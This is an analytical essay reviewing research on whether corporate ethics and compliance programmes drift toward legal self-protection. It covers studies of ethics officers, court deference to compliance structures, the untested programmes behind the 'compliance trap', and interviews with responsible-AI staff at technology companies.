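These results are also hard to apply to drift because the distinction between compliance and values doesn't match neatly with the distinction between protecting the company and preventing harm. Strict rules on payments to officials may prevent more bribery than inspiring talks do, and a programme focused on values can greatly improve a company's reputation. A shift from one orientation to the other is therefore not enough on its own to show drift.

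In a companion paper, *Integrated and decoupled corporate social performance*, Weaver, Treviño and Cochran (1999) distinguished practices that a company integrates into its ordinary work from decoupled practices, which it can easily keep separate. A code of conduct that employees sign once and file away would be easy to keep separate, while a rule against promoting managers with poor ethics records would be much harder to ignore. The researchers expected outside pressure to encourage decoupled practices and committed managers to encourage both kinds, and the data generally supported them.

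Meyer and Rowan would have predicted the first part of that result. The second part makes the first harder to apply, because committed managers also write codes and set up telephone lines. An outsider who sees only the code therefore cannot tell why the company adopted it. Companies also don't necessarily ignore the practices they could easily ignore. Weaver and colleagues therefore provide better evidence about what pressure produces than about whether a particular company is sincere.

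### Hiring an officer and paying for the work

Chandler (2014), in *Organizational Susceptibility to Institutional Complexity*, traced how companies adopted the post of ethics and compliance officer between 1990 and 2008. The guidelines had helped to create this job. The study comes closer than a one-time survey to showing what happens to a programme in the years after its creation. Chandler found that the events that led companies to create the post were different from those that drove how much they spent on it.

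Companies created the post in response to events that affected the whole field, such as a wave of scandals. What determined the resources they gave it was narrower events that affected the individual company. Suppose two banks both appoint an ethics officer in 2003, after accounting scandals at other companies. In 2005 prosecutors investigate the first bank for bribery, and it gives its officer a staff of twenty. The second bank has no trouble and its officer continues to work alone. From outside, the two banks had made the same commitment in the same year. (The banks are invented, but the pattern is Chandler's.)

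This roughly fits Meyer and Rowan's theory, but it also fits the simpler explanation that companies respond to what they stand to lose. A scandal at their own company shows managers how much of the loss they will bear, while one elsewhere shows only that the harm is possible.

Chandler's result is a reason to be cautious about treating headcount as evidence of good intentions. The best-funded ethics office in an industry may belong to the company that has recently behaved worst, and an outsider can't tell from the size of the budget whether that company is trying to prevent a repeat or to impress a judge.

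Chandler describes public attention as coming in waves that gather around particular events and then dissipate. *Organizations and ethics*, Chandler's dissertation on the same officers, describes the same pattern. Budgets that rise and fall with these waves are one sign of drift, but budgets don't necessarily fall when attention does. Some companies that hire people after a scandal may keep them for years out of habit, or because closing an ethics office looks bad. Establishing this sign of drift would therefore require evidence that resources leave a programme when attention fades, as well as evidence that attention brings them in.

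Chandler's study covers nineteen years, long enough to observe changes that Weaver and colleagues could not. However, it tracks the officer's post and resources, not the work the officer did. Suppose a company hired an officer in 1995 to advise engineers who were worried about unsafe products. By 2008 the same officer might have had the same title and a larger staff, but spent most of the week preparing documents for the company's lawyers. This would be a clear case of drift, and the study would miss it because the appointment date and budget would not show it.

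A researcher trying to detect this drift would have to collect an ethics officer's job description, case records and reports to the board from several dates, and compare the purpose of the work at each. Companies have good reasons to refuse access, since opposing lawyers could use the same files against them. This is probably why few such studies exist, even though companies have had ethics offices for three decades.

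### What judges accepted as proof

Court opinions are public, so they are easier to study over a long period. They can show what a company gained by having an ethics office, though not what the office did day to day. *When organizations rule* (Edelman, Krieger and colleagues, 2011) tested Edelman's theory of legal endogeneity on a random sample of 1,024 federal opinions on employment discrimination from 1965 to 1999.

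Trained law students checked each opinion for 45 types of structure, including anti-discrimination policies, grievance procedures and employee handbooks. The researchers distinguished three steps in how a judge might treat a structure. Reference means the judge merely mentions it. Relevance means the judge treats it as bearing on whether the employer discriminated. Deference means the judge infers from it that the employer did not discriminate, without seriously examining whether it was any good.

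*When “Best Practices” Win, Employees Lose* (Krieger, Best and Edelman, 2015) describes a hospital's appeal against a finding of race discrimination. The judges held it against the dismissed employee that he had not used the grievance procedure, although the personnel director had told him it would be "useless". They also accepted that he had lost his job in a general reduction of staff, although he was the only person to go. In another case, the company's harassment policy required an employee to complain first to her supervisor, the person she was accusing. The court recognised the problem but ruled for the company because "any reasonable policy will do".

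Other judges did examine the structures that employers cited. When a power company refused to promote a woman because of its rule against employing relatives, the court ruled for her. It found that the company had often failed to apply the rule to men whose wives worked there, and that promoting her would not have broken the rule as written. The researchers would not have counted this case as deference even if she had lost, because they counted any real examination of a structure as scrutiny, even a brief or mistaken one. Their figures therefore probably understate how often judges deferred.

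Edelman and her co-authors found that deference became more common over the period, but their estimates suggest it remained rare. In a 2008 draft of the study, they put the average probability that a district court would defer to a compliance structure at about 1%, with the odds rising by about 4% a year. Over 30 years, that growth would multiply the odds by about 3.2 (1.04³⁰), raising a probability of 1% to about 3%. An increase of that size would hardly justify much alarm about the courts.

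However, that probability appears to be for one structure at a time, and an employer can have dozens. Krieger and colleagues also counted how many of the same 1,024 opinions showed the judge deferring to at least one structure. In the district courts, where trials take place, judges did so in 20% to 30% of opinions in the 1970s and 1980s and in over 35% by 1999. In the circuit courts, which hear appeals, they did so in none of the opinions before 1980 but in almost 30% by the mid-1990s.

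The two sets of figures are compatible. Judges deferred to an average of 0.40 structures per opinion, which is just under 0.01 for each of the 45 types. They rarely deferred to any particular policy, but in discrimination cases they commonly came to defer to at least one, which is what matters to an employee who is thinking of suing.

Krieger and colleagues also ran a regression on 989 of the opinions, controlling for the type of case, the plaintiff and the court. Each structure that a judge took on trust was associated with a fall of about two-thirds in the employee's odds of winning anything, which would reduce an even chance to about one in four. The fall was only slightly larger when the judge had examined and approved the structure, so an unexamined structure was almost as good for the employer as an approved one.

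Judges deferred to nearly twice as many structures as they examined and approved. They found almost half of the structures they examined inadequate. They may have looked hardest at those that seemed suspicious, so one can't assume that half of the unexamined structures were inadequate too. But the figure suggests that scrutiny was worthwhile.

Krieger and colleagues acknowledge that a written opinion can't show whether the judge found the employer's policy persuasive or merely cited it as a respectable justification. They offer two reasons to doubt that judges were just looking for excuses. First, the link between deferring to the policy and ruling against the employee held when they compared opinions by the same judge, and it was strongest among liberal judges, who otherwise tended to favour employees. Second, the link held when the employer had asked to win without a trial, a stage at which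 judges may not draw inferences in the employer's favour. The first reason seems stronger to me, because the second assumes that judges who broke this rule did so by accident.

Deference may also have risen over time because many more employers had grievance procedures and written policies by the 1990s, so judges came across them more often. The share of opinions with some deference could have gone up even if judges were only as trusting in 1995 as in 1975. This wouldn't refute the theory, which predicts that courts will follow what has become normal among employers, but it would mean that companies had changed more than judges had. The sample also leaves out the many disputes that end before a judge writes an opinion.

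The opinions in this sample end in 1999, so nearly all the deference in them came before the two 1998 Supreme Court decisions that play a large role in Dobbin's account. Judges also deferred more in cases about an employer's motives than in cases about a hostile workplace, which was the subject of the 1998 decisions. Edelman and colleagues found that deference was most likely when judges had to rule on something they could not observe. Judges would often have to do the same when deciding whether an AI developer took reasonable care.

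Since 2017 the Justice Department has instructed prosecutors to examine compliance programmes more closely, asking whether a programme is well designed, whether the company applies it in good faith and whether it works in practice. Grilli and colleagues note that the department has also recruited former compliance staff to help answer those questions. A policy that sent employees to complain to their own harasser should fail all three tests, but outsiders will seldom learn how strictly prosecutors apply them to companies they don't charge.

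## Whether ethics and compliance programmes change what companies do

A programme that a company builds to satisfy judges may still prevent harm. A grievance procedure can get a harasser dismissed even if the employer adopted it on a lawyer's advice. If that happens often, drift toward compliance matters less than critics think, because the public gets much the same protection whatever the company's motives.

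In *Cosmetic Compliance and the Failure of Negotiated Governance*, the American law professor Krawiec (2003) doubted that compliance programmes often change what companies do. She pointed out that in fields from environmental law to employment law, a company can reduce or escape liability by showing that it had an "effective" compliance programme. Courts and regulators find effectiveness hard to judge, especially after something has gone wrong, but any company can copy the visible features of a good programme, such as a code of conduct and a training course. A company that makes money by breaking the law can therefore gain some protection without changing its conduct. Honest companies also waste money on these programmes, because some employee of a large company will eventually break the law, and the company needs the standard structures to avoid harsh treatment when that happens, even if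 it has better ways to prevent misconduct.

In one of Krawiec's cases, an employee of the Publix supermarket chain complained informally to three managers about harassment. A federal appeals court held that these complaints did not put the company on notice, because its policy named the proper channels for complaints and the employee hadn't used them. Rulings like this give employers a reason to publicise their official channels, but little reason to train managers to act on informal complaints.

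Krawiec gathered evidence on codes of ethics, programmes modelled on the sentencing guidelines, and diversity training, and found little sign that any of them deterred misconduct. Krawiec also reported that companies with guidelines-style programmes did not break the law less. Leadership and profitability seemed to matter more. Marshall Clinard interviewed 64 retired managers from Fortune 500 companies, who most often blamed illegal behaviour on the conduct and philosophy of the people at the top. In another survey, nearly 99% of managers ranked top management's support above codes and training as a way to encourage ethical conduct. Marie McKendall and colleagues found more violations of workplace safety law at less profitable companies.

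This evidence is weaker than the phrase "window dressing" suggests. Managers' opinions about what causes misconduct don't measure how much of it occurs. Krawiec also cites the survey of large companies by Weaver and colleagues as showing that managers' commitment deters misconduct better than outside pressure does, but that survey covered which ethics practices companies had adopted, not how often their staff broke the law. Programmes can also reduce misconduct even when companies that have them show no less misconduct than others. Chandler found that companies tend to spend on ethics officers after trouble of their own, so the companies with the largest programmes may have started with the most misconduct. If a programme brought such a company down to the average, a comparison with its rivals would show no effect.

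Krawiec granted that most managers are probably sincere and may use compliance structures to prevent violations. The research of the time gives much more support to the claim that nobody had shown the programmes to work than to the claim that they don't work. The first claim is weaker, but it is enough for much of the legal argument, since a court has no good reason to reduce a company's liability because of a programme that may have had no effect.

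### Rules and values inside one company

Krawiec asked whether programmes of any kind deter misconduct. The argument about drift depends just as much on whether a programme that concentrates on rules does worse than one that appeals to values. In *Compliance and values oriented ethics programs* (1999), Weaver and Treviño compared the two by surveying employees at a large financial services company. They related how employees saw the company's ethics programme to a range of attitudes and behaviour.

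Employees who thought the programme was about affirming ethical values did better on seven outcomes, while those who thought it was about compliance did better on four. When the researchers separated the two influences, the values orientation generally contributed more. Willingness to report misconduct depended on how the two orientations combined. They are not alternatives, because an employee can believe both that the company cares about honesty and that it will punish fraud.

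If these results hold elsewhere, a programme that turns toward compliance is still useful, but less so. However, all the employees worked for the same company, so Weaver and Treviño compared perceptions of one programme rather than a values programme with a compliance programme. A fair and likeable manager may also lead employees both to think better of the programme and to report problems more readily. The survey can't show what would happen if the company rewrote its training to emphasise the law.

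A company with several large offices could run a useful experiment by introducing the rewritten training in half of them, chosen at random, and comparing what employees in the two groups did over the following year. Few companies seem likely to volunteer, and one that did would still have to decide how to count misconduct.

### Few reports can mean good conduct or little scrutiny

The number of reported violations is a misleading measure of misconduct, as *Why Institutions Matter* (Chandler, 2015) showed. The study covered companies that created the post of ethics and compliance officer between 1990 and 2008, and compared the resources they gave the post with the number of ethics violations that people reported. Companies that committed either very little or a great deal to the post had few reported violations, while those in between had the most.

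Chandler's explanation is that a half-built programme raises expectations, so employees and outsiders pay more attention to the company's conduct and report things they would once have ignored. People don't bother to report when a company has done almost nothing, and they have less to report when it has done a lot. Chandler found the same pattern among people inside and outside the companies, although earlier theory had led him to expect a difference.

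Counts of reported violations can mislead, because an ethics programme may reduce violations while increasing the share that people report. Suppose one company has 100 violations a year and people report 5% of them, which gives 5 reports. A second company has an ethics officer with a small staff. It has 60 violations, but people report half of them, which gives 30 reports. A third has a large, effective ethics office and only 10 violations, of which people also report half, so it has 5 reports too. Someone who saw only the reports would think that the first and third companies were equally good and that the second had a serious problem, although the second has far fewer violations than the first.

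Chandler observed only reports of violations, so the explanation for each end of the curve is an inference. A large ethics office might also lower the count by settling complaints quietly, without improving conduct. Even if Chandler's explanation is wrong, the counts are ambiguous. Many of the older studies have the same problem, because a programme that helps people notice and report violations can raise the number of known violations and so look like a failure.

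The curve also makes drift harder to detect. If it holds for a company that is shrinking its programme, reported violations would first rise as conduct got worse, then fall as people gave up reporting. A chief executive could present the fall as a recovery. Similarly, if an AI company recorded fewer internal objections to its launches after reorganising its ethics team, nobody could interpret the drop without some independent knowledge of the products.

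### The compliance trap

Companies could test whether their own programmes work, but they mostly don't. Garrett and Mitchell (2020) explain why in *Testing Compliance*. A company that looks hard for misconduct may find it and create a record that prosecutors, people suing the company and journalists may get hold of. If it doesn't look, it can go on hoping that its programme works and say publicly that it does. Garrett and Mitchell call this the "compliance trap", in which hope leads companies to spend more on programmes while fear prevents them from finding out whether the money does any good.

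Another example with invented numbers illustrates the reasoning. A company thinks there is an even chance that its anti-bribery training doesn't work. A proper test would cost $1 million. If the test showed that the training had failed, the company could fix it and save $6 million in future fines, but the results would also become evidence in lawsuits over past bribes and add $8 million to what it expects to pay. If the test showed that the training worked, the company would gain nothing. Testing is therefore worth ½ × ($6 million − $8 million) − $1 million, a loss of $2 million, so the company doesn't test. If nobody could use the results in court, testing would be worth ½ × $6 million − $1 million, a gain of $2 million, even though the company was no more concerned about bribery.

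Lawsuits are one of several obstacles to testing these programmes. The staff who would run the test often built the programme and may not want to discover that it failed. Testing also means watching what employees do, which can make them feel distrusted. It is safer to teach everyone the rules and investigate complaints. Many compliance staff are lawyers or industry insiders with no training in designing experiments, so even those who want to test a programme may not know how. Garrett and Mitchell found a legal checklist that tells managers not to make notes about its questions or pass it round the office. This protects the company in court but makes it very hard for colleagues to learn from the answers.

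Regulators could require companies to test whether these programmes work but rarely have. Garrett examined agreements from 2001 to 2012 in which prosecutors let a company avoid conviction, usually in return for a penalty and reforms. Only 54 of 254 required the company to evaluate whether its compliance programme worked. Officials may have the same motive as managers to avoid testing, since a test could show that the reforms they demanded were a waste of money. The agency that enforces employment discrimination law often settled cases by having companies adopt measures much like those its own expert witnesses had criticised.

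Siemens, the German engineering company, is the clearest example. It paid over $1.4 billion in bribes to officials around the world, pleaded guilty to US charges in 2008 and accepted four years of supervision by two outside monitors, who could inspect sites, interview staff and test the company's systems. By all accounts the reform went well. In 2014 reporters asked the government to release the monitors' reports. The Justice Department refused, partly because the reports would give competitors a "free roadmap" to an effective programme. A judge agreed that the government could withhold much of the material as commercial information. Siemens had an understandable interest in protecting a programme it had paid for, but it is harder to see why prosecutors would want to stop other companies from learning how to prevent bribery.

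A programme that nobody tests can also end up checking only as much as its staff can handle. American banks must watch for money laundering, and Wachovia used software to flag suspicious transactions. According to the prosecution agreement, the bank had set the software to produce fewer than 100 alerts a month because it didn't have enough people to review more. Staff may have reviewed each alert properly, and the monthly figures would have looked orderly without including any information about the transactions that the software let through.

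To see how common testing was, Garrett and Mitchell had two research assistants examine the public websites of the Fortune 100, the largest American companies by revenue. The companies disclosed plenty about the structure of their programmes:

| What the company disclosed | Companies out of 100 |
|---|---|
| A code of ethics or conduct | 81 |
| A compliance programme described in some detail | 86 |
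| Training for officers and employees | 76 |
| Somewhere to report violations anonymously | 77 |
| Some effort to audit or assess compliance | 90 |

The last figure is less impressive than it looks, because for almost all of the 90 companies, "auditing" meant that anyone could report a violation and a committee could investigate it. A handful described wider efforts to manage risk, and some surveyed employees about their training. Companies may run better tests and keep quiet about them, as the theory predicts. But Garrett and Mitchell also talked to compliance chiefs and company lawyers, and learned that serious testing was not typical.

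They considered two popular remedies and thought neither was enough. The first would let a company defend itself in court by proving that it had a good programme, but few cases reach trial, and companies would still be unsure what counts as good. The second would make compliance records privileged, so opponents could not demand them. Companies would still fear disclosure, because a privilege under one state's law may not hold in federal court or abroad. Critics also worry that the privilege would hide wrongdoing. One court rejected such a privilege in an employment case because it could shut out the best evidence of intent to discriminate.

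Garrett and Mitchell propose instead that the law require public companies to test their programmes and report the methods and results to the federal government in confidence. In exchange, neither regulators nor anybody else could use the results as evidence of other offences, though regulators could punish a company for failing to report or for lying. Companies could choose to publish their results or share them with competitors. In some industries, they might also monitor each other. Siemens, for example, has offered to tell a competitor's managers if it hears that one of their agents has broken a shared code.

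In these blind tests, employees would not know that a case was artificial. A bank might add an invented suspicious transaction to the day's work and see whether anyone flags it. A factory might do the same with a borderline emissions reading, and a company that works in countries where bribery is common could have someone ask its staff for a bribe. Many companies already run a similar test by sending employees fake phishing emails.

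Under this bargain, a company could report a failing programme year after year without penalty, and the public would never know. Garrett and Mitchell would leave the choice of compliance measures to the company. Still, the victims of misconduct lose little if the test would otherwise never take place, and the government would at least learn which kinds of programme tend to work.

AI developers publish safety reports, but these describe tests of their models, not of the programme. To test the programme, a developer could plant a known fault in a model and see whether its reviewers find it before launch. It could also check whether product managers act on the reviewers' warnings. A poor result would embarrass the developer and might be expensive in a later lawsuit.

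### More money and repeated offences

Large companies now spend far more on compliance than they did when Krawiec was writing. JP Morgan added over 3,000 compliance staff after a trading scandal. Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange, agreed in 2023 to pay more than $4.3 billion in penalties, accepted outside monitors and reportedly spent over $200 million on compliance in 2024. Root Martinez (2026), in *Purpose-Driven Compliance*, argues that much of this spending is misdirected, because companies have built programmes where enforcement has been heavy, such as bribery, money laundering and privacy, and enforcers' priorities often differ from the main risks of a particular business.

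On this view, enforcement determines where companies look for misconduct and how much of it they tolerate. Enforcers don't expect a programme to prevent every violation, and companies hold themselves to the same standard. Root Martinez thinks this is dangerous, because research in behavioural ethics suggests that tolerating small violations can lead to larger ones, and argues that a company should set its own ethical standards based on its purpose and what could go wrong in pursuing it.

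Root Martinez points to companies that keep offending. In 2012 HSBC agreed to pay $1.256 billion to avoid prosecution over money laundering. A year after that agreement expired, the bank made another and paid over $100 million to resolve fraud charges. Some parent companies have had as many as 225 cases with penalties of at least $1 million each.

These examples are troubling, but they can't show that compliance programmes fail. A large company with hundreds of subsidiaries can have more cases than a small one even if its staff are more honest, and nobody knows how many cases it would have had without a programme. HSBC's second case concerned fraud, so its new controls on money laundering may have worked. If so, that supports Root Martinez's main argument, because a bank that improves only what prosecutors have just punished is likely to commit its next offence in a different area.

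An enforcement-driven programme shows one sign of drift, because a law or a prosecution triggers its work. Whether that is bad for the public depends on how well enforcers choose their targets. The proposed cure is also demanding, because a bank that would bear only a small share of some harm has little financial reason to focus its compliance programme on that harm, however well it understands its own purpose.

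### Conditions under which programmes worked

The best evidence that internal programmes can change an outcome comes from employment. *Best Practices or Best Guesses?* (Kalev, Dobbin and Kelly, 2006) examines 708 private American workplaces from 1971 to 2002. Employers above a certain size must report the race and sex of their staff to the federal government every year. The study combined these reports with a survey on the history of each workplace's diversity measures to compare who held management jobs before and after each measure began. Most earlier studies covered only one or two points in time.

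One study compared seven measures companies use to diversify their management. Diversity training and performance reviews that graded managers on diversity did the least to raise the proportion of managers who were white women, black women or black men. Mentoring and networking programmes had modest effects. The broadest gains followed measures that made someone responsible for the result: an affirmative action plan with goals and an officer in charge, a full-time diversity manager, or a committee drawn from different departments. White women gained the most and black men the least.

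Training, reviews, mentoring and networking also worked better where a person or committee was in charge of progress. Kalev and colleagues explain this with the theory of decoupling. If everyone shares responsibility for diversity but it is nobody's main job, managers with production targets to meet will neglect it. Somebody who checks the figures every year can notice that a department is falling behind and raise it with the manager. Kalev told the Stanford Social Innovation Review (2007) that people wrongly assume "the solution is just to reverse the cause", for example by training prejudice out of managers.

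Garrett and Mitchell note that the gains were modest even for the better measures. Employers who appoint a diversity manager may already have decided to promote more women. The federal forms also put everyone above first-line supervisor into one category, so the study's results would have shown progress even if women and black employees had moved only into junior management.

Even so, if an AI company closes its central ethics team and says that responsible development is now everyone's responsibility, Kalev and colleagues would expect the arrangement to fail unless particular people in the product groups have the task of following it up. Their study also complicates a simple theory of drift, because some of the responsible officers existed only because the law required them. In 1971 the government ordered federal contractors to write annual plans and appoint someone with the authority and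 resources to carry them out. Employers under these rules saw stronger effects from some of their other programmes.

An office can bring about change indirectly. Kalev and colleagues cite research by Edelman and Petterson which found that equal opportunity departments did not increase diversity on their own, but expanded recruitment programmes that did. Targets can also help when companies miss them. Jonathan Leonard studied 3,091 contractors and found that the goals they set had positive effects on hiring, although the goals were wildly optimistic and almost no employer met them. A published promise may therefore improve a company's conduct even if the company fails to keep it, and counting broken promises would miss this.

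Diversity managers had an advantage that AI safety staff usually lack, because companies already report the share of black women in management each year. Outsiders can inspect pollution too. In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, Short and Toffel (2010) asked when a facility that had promised to police itself would go on to improve its compliance. They used data from 1993 to 2003 on a sample of American industrial facilities under the Clean Air Act, the main federal law on air pollution.

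Facilities were more likely to keep the promise if regulators watched them and their competitors closely. They were also more likely to keep it if they had made it without an explicit threat of punishment. These results can fit together because a company can experience inspection and threats differently. Suppose a factory manager volunteers to look for leaks, knowing that inspectors visit every plant in the area. The manager has reason to do the work properly and no reason to fear that a rival will save money by cheating. A manager who makes the same promise because a regulator has threatened a fine may lose interest as soon as the regulator is satisfied. Short and Toffel offer roughly this interpretation, that enforcement can support or undermine a company's own motivation to behave well.

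Regulators did not assign inspections or threats at random, so other differences between the facilities could explain part of the result. Plants that made promises under threat were probably in more trouble to begin with. Heavy inspection is less likely to have created a false impression of success, since inspectors who visit more often should find more violations. Outside inspection also seems to have helped in the very different field of employment. In a study that Garrett and Mitchell describe, Kalev and Dobbin found that federal compliance reviews increased the number of minority staff at government contractors, though less in the 1980s than in the 1970s.

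This may look inconsistent with the finding by Weaver and colleagues that outside pressure encourages practices that companies can easily keep separate from their work. A likely explanation is that the outsiders were looking at different things. A company under pressure to have an ethics programme can satisfy people by producing one, but a written policy is much less likely to satisfy an inspector who measures chimney emissions or a reviewer who examines whom a contractor has hired.

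Facilities with a history of poor compliance were significantly less likely to keep their promises. Short and Toffel concluded that self-regulation can't replace ordinary enforcement, and is a particularly doubtful way to reform companies that already struggle to obey the law. A regulator could therefore let companies with good records police themselves more, while still inspecting them, and rely on fines for the others. In a new industry such as AI, few companies have a long enough record for a regulator to know which group they belong in.

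## Interviews with people who do ethics work in technology companies

Researchers who studied the older programmes mostly counted offices, officers and court opinions. Those who study AI companies have more often asked staff what they do and what happens when they object. Interviews can show how a warning fails to get from the person who wrote it to the manager who had to act on it. They are much less useful for showing how often this happens or whether it has become more common.

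### Work that nobody had assigned

One of the earliest studies, *Owning Ethics* (2019) by Jacob Metcalf, Emanuel Moss and danah boyd, examined "ethics owners", the employees responsible for ethics inside technology companies. As Ali and colleagues summarise it, three beliefs common in these companies conflict with ethics work: technological solutionism (social problems have technical fixes), meritocracy (the ablest people rise and can be trusted to decide) and market fundamentalism (the market should settle what is worth doing). An ethics owner whose colleagues hold all three can easily propose a better bias test, but would find it much harder to propose that outsiders should have a say or that the company should give up a profitable product, because those ideas sound naive to such colleagues even if nobody forbids them.

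These beliefs existed before the ethics owners arrived, so they better explain why a programme would be narrow from the start than why it would become narrower over time.

In late 2019 Rakova and colleagues interviewed 26 people at 19 organisations for *Where Responsible AI meets Reality*. Fourteen worked on responsible AI alone, and eleven did it as volunteers on top of their official jobs. Most described work that began only when journalists or regulators applied pressure. Some used the threat of such pressure in meetings, asking what would happen if ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, found out. In several cases, a company created a full-time team only after volunteers had looked for bias in models that were about to go into use. Some volunteers risked their careers, and many had trouble explaining the work in their performance reviews.

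Companies that had only ever acted under pressure could not have drifted into doing so. But the volunteers often chose problems they thought mattered, and that could change once the work became a job with a budget and targets. Some interviewees at organisations that had begun to build formal processes described incentives that discouraged people from dealing with the problems they found. For example, these organisations rewarded complex technical solutions whether or not they were needed. Rakova and colleagues concluded that some of the new structures were leading organisations away from what the staff hoped for.

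Other changes helped, including internal review boards, a route for taking problems to senior managers and roles that spanned several product groups. The researchers also held a workshop at a machine learning conference, where 13 small groups discussed an imaginary AI company. Several groups wanted people at many levels to be able to veto a system, with no one able to overrule them. The workshop is evidence of what people already interested in responsible AI want, but it did not test whether vetoes work.

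### Launches, metrics and reorganisations

The 25 people Ali and colleagues interviewed mostly found their coworkers agreeable. One, whom the researchers call Sam, said nobody was hostile to her suggestions but everyone was under pressure to release the product. Product managers, who decide what a team builds and when, controlled the time and money an ethics check would need. They often asked for advice only after engineers had trained the model, when any serious change would delay the launch. A former engineer said that sometimes no vice president would support the ethics team if it interfered with a launch.

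Metrics were a second barrier. Technology companies guide their decisions by a few "North Star" figures, such as revenue or monthly users, and judge employees by their contribution to them. James, an intern at a company that made its money from keeping users engaged, had to look for evidence that the company would lose more money by leaving harmful activity alone than by slowing it down. The company demanded near-certainty before it would accept less engagement, and he never saw anyone produce evidence that strong. Engineers also liked having a number to aim for. When one interviewee recommended a fairness toolkit, they asked whether the passing score was 80% or 85%, and there was often no good answer.

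Frequent reorganisations made ethics work harder because staff lost knowledge and allies. James had three bosses in three months. His company may not have meant to harm its ethics programme, since many software companies reorganise teams simply to stay flexible.

Four of the 25 interviewees worked in machine learning without a focus on ethics. One of them, a director, said he had never needed his company's fairness team because the company was well managed and fairness problems rarely came up. Academics had repeatedly criticised that company's algorithms for racial bias. The researchers also wrote to ten product managers they knew at large technology companies. Six replied, and only one had heard of a responsible AI team at their company. Six replies are far too few to establish a rate, but they suggest that some of these teams were hardly visible to the people they were supposed to influence.

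Objecting could also be risky. Dave, who had started AI ethics work at his previous company, left because he expected to discover a serious fault just before a launch and have to act as a whistleblower without protection. Many interviewees thought that women and people from ethnic minorities ran greater risks, although they often felt most obliged to speak. If the people most willing to object are also the most likely to leave, a programme could become more cautious without any change to its mandate. Testing this would require following people after they left, which the researchers did not do.

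### Measuring a problem and fixing it

By 2023 some companies had been doing ethics work for several years, so researchers could ask whether established ethics procedures changed products. *Minimum Viable Ethics* (Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer, 2024) reports interviews with 26 people in the United States who worked on AI ethics at eight technology companies, or had done so in the previous three years. Five of the companies sold mainly to businesses and three ran social media platforms.

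The more developed programmes had real procedures. At one company, a responsible AI review was a normal part of releasing a product, like the reviews for privacy, security and accessibility. Some senior leaders read the documents closely and asked about data that looked cherry-picked. Ethics staff had built fairness measures into the system for comparing versions of a product, so engineers saw these measures beside the business figures.

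These staff had much more control over measuring problems than over fixing them. Many told Ahlawat and colleagues that they had little insight into how product teams decided what to do with their findings. One said of a fairness measure that "getting it included is one thing, having people take action on it is another". Product teams have more reason to resist a remedy, which may mean dropping a feature or losing a month, than a measurement, which rarely gets in their way.

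An applied scientist recalled being told, for one major launch, that the product would ship in three months and that "it doesn't matter what you find or what you think." The company had well-defined ethics guidelines and release procedures, so it would have scored well on a survey of programme maturity. Formal procedures gave ethics teams more bargaining power but not the final say.

Many of the staff did not think they should have power over product decisions. They saw their job as giving good information to product managers, who also had to consider cost and usefulness. The applied scientist was frustrated when product teams gave up ethics for speed, but still thought it right that those teams made the decision. This makes an ethics team's lack of power harder to interpret, because outsiders may take it for defeat when the team's members consider it a sensible division of labour.

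Product teams often preferred quick patches to lasting repairs. Before a public demonstration, one company added a list of blocked words, which broke other systems. In another case, the ethics team wanted to restrict sensitive requests to a generative AI product. The product team kept the feature, which it thought would help sales, but accepted more cautious settings elsewhere. Company staff already knew about some of the faults that made the news after a release.

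Ahlawat and colleagues suggest recording how often managers approve product changes that push a bias measure past its threshold. This would be a good way to look for drift. If the threshold stayed the same and managers approved 10% of such changes one year and 40% three years later, the programme would have lost power, regardless of its policies.

### Regulation, quality and crisis

Ethics staff who can't order a change have to argue for it. Ahlawat and colleagues found three kinds of argument that worked:

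| How staff present the concern | Why managers listen | What tends to lose out |
|---|---|---|
| Regulation | The company could face a lawsuit, a fine or damage to its reputation | Harms that no current or likely law covers |
| Product quality | Users will have a better product and keep using it | Harms to small groups, or harms that fixing would make the product less profitable |
| Crisis response | The company is in the news, or an election or public unrest has raised the stakes | Harms that have not yet caused a scandal |

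Regulation was the most effective argument. Privacy and civil rights law had led some companies to set up well-funded teams to document their models or make ad delivery fairer. The argument that ethics work improves product quality appealed to people who had no interest in ethics as such. Kate, whom Ali and colleagues interviewed, rarely used the words "fairness" or "ethics" with product teams and offered to help them make a better product instead. Some staff used this language as a tactic, while others believed that an ethical product was one that worked well for everybody.

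A crisis gave ethics teams unusual freedom, and the effects could last. One engineer developed a way to distinguish types of sensitive content for use in high-risk periods, and this grew into a wider project. Reactive work can therefore lead to preventive work, the opposite of a drift toward compliance and reputation management.

Concerns that fitted none of the three arguments usually led to no action. One manager said that if a fairness problem posed no near-term legal risk and fixing it would hurt the product, "there's just virtually no way to get that work on the road today". An engineer wanted to help people find better local content about civic life, but the team that owned the product objected that there was too little of this content to affect its main targets. The idea might have been poor, but the team objected to its scale rather than its value.

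The limits on ethics work can change even when the subject stays the same. In some of the studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed, work on explaining AI decisions gained support once customers asked for it. A company can therefore start treating a concern as a matter of product quality because a large customer complains, although the harm is the same as before. This helps people whose concerns are shared by large customers. Rejected job applicants and people in the background of photographs are usually not customers themselves, so they are less likely to benefit.

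### One concern on its way to a launch

These arguments can narrow the work without anyone intending it. In an invented example, a job website plans to launch a tool that summarises each application for employers. A researcher on the ethics team tries it and writes down a concern that applicants cannot see or correct a summary that may lose them an interview.

The launch is twelve weeks away. The product manager is sympathetic and asks how big the problem is. The researcher can't put a number on being unable to see something, so she counts mistakes instead and finds them in 6% of the summaries. The manager understands this at once, because employers won't pay for unreliable summaries. Engineers reduce this to 2%.

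A company lawyer then asks whether the tool makes mistakes about some groups more often than others, since discrimination law covers hiring. It makes mistakes about 3% of women and 1% of men, partly because it misreads career breaks. The lawyer won't approve the launch until the engineers fix this, so they get the figure for women down to 1%. Meanwhile, a newspaper reports that a rival's tool has insulted an applicant's religion. The communications team panics, and the engineers block words about religion and ethnicity. This stops the summaries from insulting anyone's faith, but it also removes the five years that one applicant spent running a Muslim youth charity.

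By launch week, the tool is far more accurate than it was, and it no longer makes more mistakes about women than about men. But if it writes a million summaries a year, 10,000 applicants will have mistakes in their summaries that they can't see. A page where applicants could check them would take six weeks to build. Employers haven't asked for it, and the lawyer knows of no law that requires it, so the manager puts it on the list for a later release. Two months later the company reorganises the team, and the new manager finds a file that describes the ethics review as complete.

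Everyone in this example did their job reasonably well, and most of their changes protected applicants. But a concern about whether people could answer a judgment about them became an accuracy target. Next time, the researcher may raise only the error rate. Ahlawat and colleagues found that staff narrowed their requests and projects because they anticipated how product teams would respond. One interviewee also described the social harm of blocking or changing a model's output because it contained certain identity terms, much as the word filter does in this example.

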